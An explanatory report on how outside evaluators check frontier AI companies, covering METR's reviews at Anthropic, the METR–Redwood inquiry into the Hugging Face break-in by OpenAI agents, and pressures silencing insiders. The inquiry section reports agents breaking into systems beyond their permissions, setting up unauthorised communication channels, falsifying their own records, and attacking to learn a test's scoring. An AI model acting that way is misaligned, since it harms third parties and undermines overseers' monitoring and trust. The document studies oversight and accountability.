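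Anthropic also let METR publish some harsh criticism in the misalignment review. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read examples that were missing from the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for not using its veto here. But when a company holds a veto, outsiders see only the reviews it lets through, so one critical review cannot show that the company would have allowed a harsher one.

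The misalignment review came out five days after Anthropic announced much wider access for evaluators, but METR had agreed to do it earlier, on the old terms. Anyone citing an evaluator's report should check which terms applied to it rather than assume they match the company's latest announcement.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The acceleration assessment took the most work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on it at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, or a little over half a year of one person's time. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

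*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models itself. In this one respect, it had less access than in the four-company pilot. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, which matters because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor.

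METR could compare what staff said with other data. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The employees may have been right about their own tasks, but an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait for computing power, and it may not produce anything useful. METR estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up by a factor of about two. A policy report that quoted only the polls would have greatly exaggerated the effect on overall progress.

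The interviews were more useful for explaining the change, though Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they were now trying far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A journalist who had talked to only one of the two researchers could have become confident in that researcher's explanation.

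Two other facts about the process affect how far to trust the result. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. So outsiders can't infer that the answer would have been embarrassing, but they also have no independent confirmation of anything Anthropic says about the split. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

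### When the best evidence is missing

METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it could not share most of the evidence behind them, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It said these restrictions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

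They can rely on it less for some claims than for others. The public part of the argument rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different analytical assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

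Taking the hidden evidence into account, METR judged overall that the true figure is around two, though 1.3 or three would not be surprising. The public range of 1.1 to 2.9 is similar. The comparison is rough, because the public range comes from varying the assumptions and METR's is an informal judgment. But it suggests that readers who don't trust METR at all can still come close to its headline estimate, and that they mainly lose a reason to rule out the lowest figures.

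Other claims depend much more on trusting METR. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the rival explanations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is perhaps the most important finding for policy, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A policy report can cite the doubling as a finding with published support, but it should present the lack of bottlenecks as METR's opinion.

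The hidden evidence is probably richer than what METR published, but it doesn't seem to have settled the matter even for the people who saw it. METR found it more informative, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The METR team was also not unanimous about the doubling. This uncertainty is a reason not to assume that the hidden evidence is more alarming, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that a stronger case exists than the one it was allowed to make publicly.

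Anthropic's August report is a rare case where the effect of a redaction is visible, because METR was later able to describe the private version. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. One of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was.

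This is a good reason to read published claims about thresholds closely. If a company writes that it has not reached a threshold, an interviewer or an official can ask for its central estimate and the range around it. The company may refuse, but the question is specific enough that a refusal is informative.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is in charge of the company's policy on managing severe risks, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors.

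These are serious reasons. A detailed account of how a company sped up its research would partly be instructions for doing the same, so anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly should want those instructions kept private, whatever they think of Anthropic's commercial interests. A precise description of a gap in a company's monitoring could also help an attacker until the company closes it.

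Outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction fits the stated reason. METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, according to its October 2026 statement of its approach to risk assessment. The company gives up very little secrecy by granting this right. Keeping figures from the public also seems a weak reason for dropping the check on computing power, because METR could have examined them in private and published one sentence about them.

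Companies will share more if they trust the evaluator not to leak. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But this means fewer of their colleagues can notice a mistake.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process and finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting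 firm Accenture.

Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In the acceleration assessment, for example, the conclusions were public but most of the best evidence was hidden.

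The main advantage over a questionnaire is that evaluators can find things they did not know to ask about. Even the prospect of an outside review can bring problems to light. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR in August when it found a set that its July search had missed. It identified a fourth break-in, from January, after having already disclosed three. No evaluator had asked about that case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

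Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the whole arrangement is inadequate because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority beyond what Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

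METR has some financial independence. According to METR, it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free, and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. METR has also contradicted Anthropic on important points in its reviews, which is better evidence of independence than a funding policy. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic cancelled a check partway through the acceleration assessment, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, but an evaluator with more to lose might not.

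Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In the United States, those supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so oversight can be useful even when its findings are secret. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, and they can order it to change its practices. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions but cannot make a company do anything.

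### Access that a company cannot refuse

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which, by Anthropic's description, companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge is loose enough that a company could arguably meet it with a review like the one in October, in which the evaluators saw a single document and the company could veto the result.

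Congress could demand the missing evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees, adding that Congress should want to see METR's full report. Legislators could then judge whether the redactions were reasonable, possibly in a closed session. But this risks punishing Anthropic for letting evaluators in. A developer that had never allowed such an assessment would have no report for Congress to demand, and others might follow its example.

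A law that applied to every frontier developer would avoid this problem. Transformer reported in December 2026 on a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would not need an invitation, and a company could not quietly withdraw after reading an unfavourable draft assessment. They would still need enough expertise to know what to look for, and company staff willing to tell them where to look.

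## Investigating an incident on the company's premises

Evaluators who enter a company after something has gone wrong usually have less time than those who plan an assessment months ahead, and the company's own staff are still working out what happened. METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is a useful example because METR published the terms, the schedule and a long account of the limitations along with its findings.

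Three people did the work on OpenAI's premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was contracting with METR. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. That makes 18 person-days on site, compared with more than half a person-year for METR's later study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

### The terms

The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, and the team started that evening. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions:

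1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. It is sensible because many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, but the answer could also shift some responsibility to the outside researchers who built the test.

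As usual, METR took no payment but used the company's models for free, in this case about $400,000 worth. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could publish the inquiry's general scope and terms, which is why outsiders can criticise the arrangement. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each important redaction. METR also states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, although METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. These are weaker evidence of an agent's motives, because readers see METR's interpretation instead of the agent's own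 words.

OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Staff and records

The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, most of them during the first visit. It had asked for people investigating the incident, and it questioned them about the agents' behaviour and how they had put together the records OpenAI was handing over. An outsider can't tell from the files alone what is missing, but the person who ran the search can explain what they searched for.

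The interviews also produced information about events outside the agreed dates. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. METR could not pursue this because the causes in training were out of scope. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, OpenAI wrote that it believed the unauthorised communication had started in a similar way, as a side effect of training agents to work in groups. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has tested the explanation.

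All seven questions were about the agents or the test, so the inquiry had no reason to ask the on-call staff why they had let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. They received a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

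### How the return visits changed the findings

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the team started with a partial reconstruction of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and got another 200 or so transcripts, but the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day. In their first report, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions.

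On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a detailed list of the records they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They offered to proceed without those records if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose that option because rebuilding the full records would take substantial extra time. It also invited the team back to ask questions about the records it already had.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators worked out roughly when each action had happened and began to match messages to the agents that wrote them. This showed that most of the activity was missing from their transcripts, and they wrote in their next draft that they might have missed important events. On 12 August OpenAI confirmed the problem with its own check and offered a much larger set of transcripts, which the team analysed on 15 and 16 August.

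After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Once it had almost all the transcripts, it could follow the large joint projects from beginning to end, and it discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. The team also learned that a word that kept appearing on the board, which it had thought referred to a phase of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one coordinating much of the work.

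If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, METR would have published a much vaguer report, or one with serious mistakes. Investigators who can't negotiate a longer stay in advance can still describe the gaps in a draft that the company will read before publication, as this team did. OpenAI then had to choose between supplying the records and letting the public read that they were missing.

### Estimating what was missing

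METR's method for measuring the gaps would work in other investigations where two records describe the same events. An agent must have written each message on the board, so if the transcripts were complete, investigators could trace every message to the point in a transcript where an agent wrote it. The share of randomly chosen messages they can trace therefore estimates the share of the agents' activity that the transcripts cover.

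| Check | Transcripts | Messages checked | Traced to an agent in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, second visit | About 285 | 15 about the attack, from a random 100 | 3 (20%) |
| OpenAI, more thorough search | About 285 | The same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| OpenAI, larger sample | About 285 | About 300 clearly about the attack, from a random 2,000 | 25% |
| METR, third visit | About 1,300 | A random 100 | 99 (99%) |

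The check on 15 messages was too small to give a precise estimate, since tracing three of them is compatible with a true share between about 4% and 48%. But it did show that a great deal was probably missing. With 300 messages, the margin of error is only about five percentage points either way. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%, a little above the 25% it had traced, because a search sometimes misses a message that is there.

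Much of the improvement came from a change in how OpenAI selected the transcripts. It had found the early ones by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in, so it could easily miss an agent whose part in the attack nobody had yet noticed. For the third visit, it supplied every transcript from the test between 7 and 13 July that referred to the main message board. This rule doesn't depend on what the company already believes about the incident, and an outsider can judge whether it is reasonable.

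Of the 100 messages in the last check, METR found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely author of six more. With only one failure, agents outside the set are unlikely to have written more than about 5% of the messages on the board. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had short gaps or ended early, and METR concluded that its records captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

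These figures cover only the main board in that one week, and agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system, which METR thought plausible but did not check carefully. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over the system to delete messages. METR saw no successful deletions and thought them unlikely, but could not rule them out. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though METR noticed no cuts itself.

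### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said agents first gained administrator access to its software store on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. METR's transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Apart from one transcript from 26 June, which METR had requested, everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI assured the team that no critical steps were missing between those dates.

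The agreement excluded the earlier use of message boards during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. This second attack had given them full administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI wrote about most of these subjects itself. It reported, for example, that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a test that used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Both claims may be true, and both matter for judging whether the remedies are adequate, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication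 and had no mandate to confirm anything in it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser that helped validate key findings, so the company had some outside help with the security questions.

The two reports are easy to confuse. OpenAI described METR and Redwood's work as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues involved in this incident". A reader could reasonably think this included why the models behaved as they did, but the agreement ruled out that question. Anyone who cites an outside inquiry to support a company's claim should check that the investigators were allowed to examine that claim.

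### The missing model and the AI analysts

The investigators could not run the main model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. However, it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but not test what they would do in a slightly different situation.

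The team also had far more text than it could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even at one million tokens each, reading all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the initial limit.

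These AI analysts made mistakes that the team sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team did not have time to absorb much of the output from three of its twelve main searches. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

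GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR found no evidence that Sol had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators warned that relying on AI could weaken their work, according to *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

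A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, but using one would normally mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. Investigators could avoid that by running an openly available model on the company's own machines. They could then compare its answers with those of the company's model on a sample of transcripts.

### Too narrow, or a good precedent?

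The inquiry drew immediate criticism. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Citing the New York Times, he said that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether the company had refused any of the investigators' requests, and gave it until 24 September to answer.

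METR's account partly answers him. OpenAI did not supply the broader records METR proposed on 3 August, but by mid-August it had provided most of what METR asked for in a revised proposal. The original agreement was the more serious restriction, because investigators have little reason to request records about subjects they have agreed not to examine.

Blumenthal's letter also contains the best evidence that the dates were too narrow. Other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June, before nearly all of METR's records begin. METR's estimate that it had over 90% of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July could still be right, but that week may be a small part of what happened. Blumenthal also quoted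 an OpenAI employee, who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. METR had agreed not to investigate whether the July attack belonged to a broader pattern.

The investigators reply that OpenAI set an "excellent precedent". It let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, gave them raw chains of thought, made staff available during an unusually busy period and invited the team back twice when the records proved incomplete. Through the visits, the investigators also found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it was scored. Forlini reported that many people thought the agents had done it to steal the answers.

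The praise deserves some skepticism because METR was worried about putting other companies off. But the two sides are mostly judging different things. OpenAI gave unusually good access to the material it had agreed to show, and it also chose which dates to include. A company that copies the whole arrangement could get credit for an independent inquiry while keeping its most embarrassing weeks out of it. To address this, Blumenthal wants the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act to make independent audits mandatory.

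Outsiders later examined one of the excluded subjects. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The results are evidence of how the safeguards worked in the autumn, after OpenAI had begun to strengthen them, rather than of how they failed in July.

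### What a root-cause inquiry needs

METR had published its own standard for this kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. It says an inquiry should establish what happened, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

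METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits that description well. Its narrow scope becomes a problem if nobody does the longer inquiry afterwards. METR's publication list up to early November includes no second investigation of the July attack.

The checklist below restates METR's access requests as questions about the next inquiry. Without the access covered by the first and fourth items, investigators can describe what the agents did but must rely on the company to explain why.

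| Question to ask | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Could the investigators run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations? | No. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Did they have complete transcripts, or the test environments, so that they could reconstruct events? | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July, and one from before |
| Could they interview staff? | Yes, nine researchers in some depth |
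| Could they use AI to search the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training? | No. OpenAI searched its own training records and published some results |
| For a deeper inquiry, could they have a model retrained without parts of its training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears? | No |

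## Contracts, dismissals and other pressures that keep insiders silent

The nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR and Redwood about the Hugging Face break-in had their employer's permission, but most insiders who know something worrying don't have permission to discuss it. Before talking, they have to consider their contract, savings, sometimes their visa, and their standing with people they may want to work with again. Even permission may not protect them. About five weeks after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's technical contact, and the two sides still disagree about why.

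### What employees sign

Non-disclosure agreements have legitimate uses, such as stopping an engineer from taking training methods to a competitor. But their wording is often broad enough to cover almost anything an employee learns at work, including a bad result on a safety test. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the company would eventually lose. Whistleblower law gives limited help, since most of it protects reports of lawbreaking and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

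A non-disparagement agreement is harder to justify than a confidentiality agreement because it protects the company's reputation rather than its secrets. A former employee could break one by calling the company's published safety plan weak.

Arbitration clauses send disputes with the employer to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearings are normally closed and few documents become public, so a researcher who searches court records for past retaliation may find nothing, even when employees complained and won. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view. Meta's use of one against Sarah Wynn-Williams shows that they can also stop someone from speaking.

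### How equity discourages criticism

AI researchers receive much of their pay as company equity, which usually vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. Anyone who resigns or loses their job gives up the unvested part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. An employee with milder worries would have had an obvious reason to wait two months, and there is often another vesting date after that.

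Vested equity can also keep people financially tied to a company after they leave. Shares in a private company have no open market, so holders often need the company's permission to sell. Fortune's *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued. Former employees in this position lose money if their criticism lowers the share price.

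### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used vested equity to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox on 17 May, reporting that the exit agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

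*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the main findings of a second Vox story, published on 22 May, about how the company pressured people to sign its documents. In two cases, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling it.

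People had speculated about why senior staff were leaving OpenAI, but the secrecy clause barred former employees from even saying that a contract stopped them from answering. An interviewer who gets no reply from former employees therefore should not conclude that they have no complaints. The interviewer may learn more by asking the company which clauses its exit paperwork contains and whether it will release a particular person from them in writing.

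Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he was risking at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo has said it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him.

OpenAI retreated within a week:

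- On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".
- On 22 May Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).
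- On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. That covered Kokotajlo. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork.

Altman may well be right that OpenAI had never taken back equity, but the threat had worked on most people without the company carrying it out. His claim not to have known is harder to assess. Business Insider noted that Vox had published an April 2023 document with Altman's signature, and Gizmodo took the leaked papers to suggest that he knew. The signature shows that he had the chance to know, but executives sign long documents without reading every clause.

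Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter, quoted by Hasnain, that required people to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", and a condition stated that clearly is hard to overlook.

NBC Los Angeles reported that the release covered former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority. Employees who could negotiate a mutual clause were probably more senior than most, so the exception may cover some of the people who know the most. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise left the law unchanged, so any other frontier developer could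 propose similar terms.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, including Kokotajlo, and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault, and that some of them feared retaliation. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who signed by name was a researcher at Google DeepMind.

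The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles, and the record since then is mixed:

1. *No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested equity.* OpenAI had mostly promised this twelve days before the letter, apart from the mutual clauses. The promise is voluntary.
2. *A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.* This is partly met. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, but the signatories also wanted one that reached outside the company.
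3. *A culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.* The evidence conflicts. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that their dismissal from OpenAI had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that year for slower development of frontier AI. Signing a petition about the whole industry alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than criticising a manager's decision, but it is still open dissent.
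4. *No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.* This is the furthest from being met. OpenAI's promises in 2024 were about criticism, not confidential information. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Bullock and Arnold support, would not protect disclosures to the media.

### Visas, reputation and loyalty

Changing the contracts would leave other pressures in place. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their jobs. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Their family's right to stay may depend on the same visa. This can discourage them from speaking even if their employer never threatens them. Researchers who interview insiders should keep a source's nationality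 and visa status out of their notes, because these details can identify the person and show others how to put pressure on them.

The field is also small. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misalignment. People move between so few organisations that a bad reference can hurt their chances at almost any of them. An accusation of mishandling confidential information is especially damaging, because every developer and outside evaluator needs staff it can trust with secrets. Public attention sometimes offsets this damage, but most insiders who speak will never be as well known as Coxon, whose resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios.

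A company can also discourage criticism without punishing anyone. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he is right, the only effect outsiders would see is that certain papers never appeared.

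Loyalty keeps some people quiet even when they are not afraid. Korbak and two colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives". Employees who feel this way will usually take a problem to their managers first, and may think that a scandal would mainly help a less careful competitor or that publicity would make AI less safe. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported concerns about how well people could monitor OpenAI's latest Astra model. The three researchers deny leaking the story and write that it undermined their own effort to get several companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people cannot follow.

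### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to offer AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety, and the company dismissed her within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

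Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. It would help to know whether the discrimination complaint came before or after her objections, who investigated it, and what the company had done in similar cases. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case as part of a pattern of silenced insiders, though they concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation. A policy report can safely write that OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a product, and give both explanations, but it cannot write that her opposition was the reason for the dismissal.

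### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

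The three replied on 8 October with social media posts and a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The reasons in this table come from the three people themselves, because OpenAI has not published its case against each person.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time |
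| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any. He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents, and believed that senior colleagues supported the work |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

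Korbak added that OpenAI told him this only verbally and gave "no details on what I said or did or when", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company called this a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. The company also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

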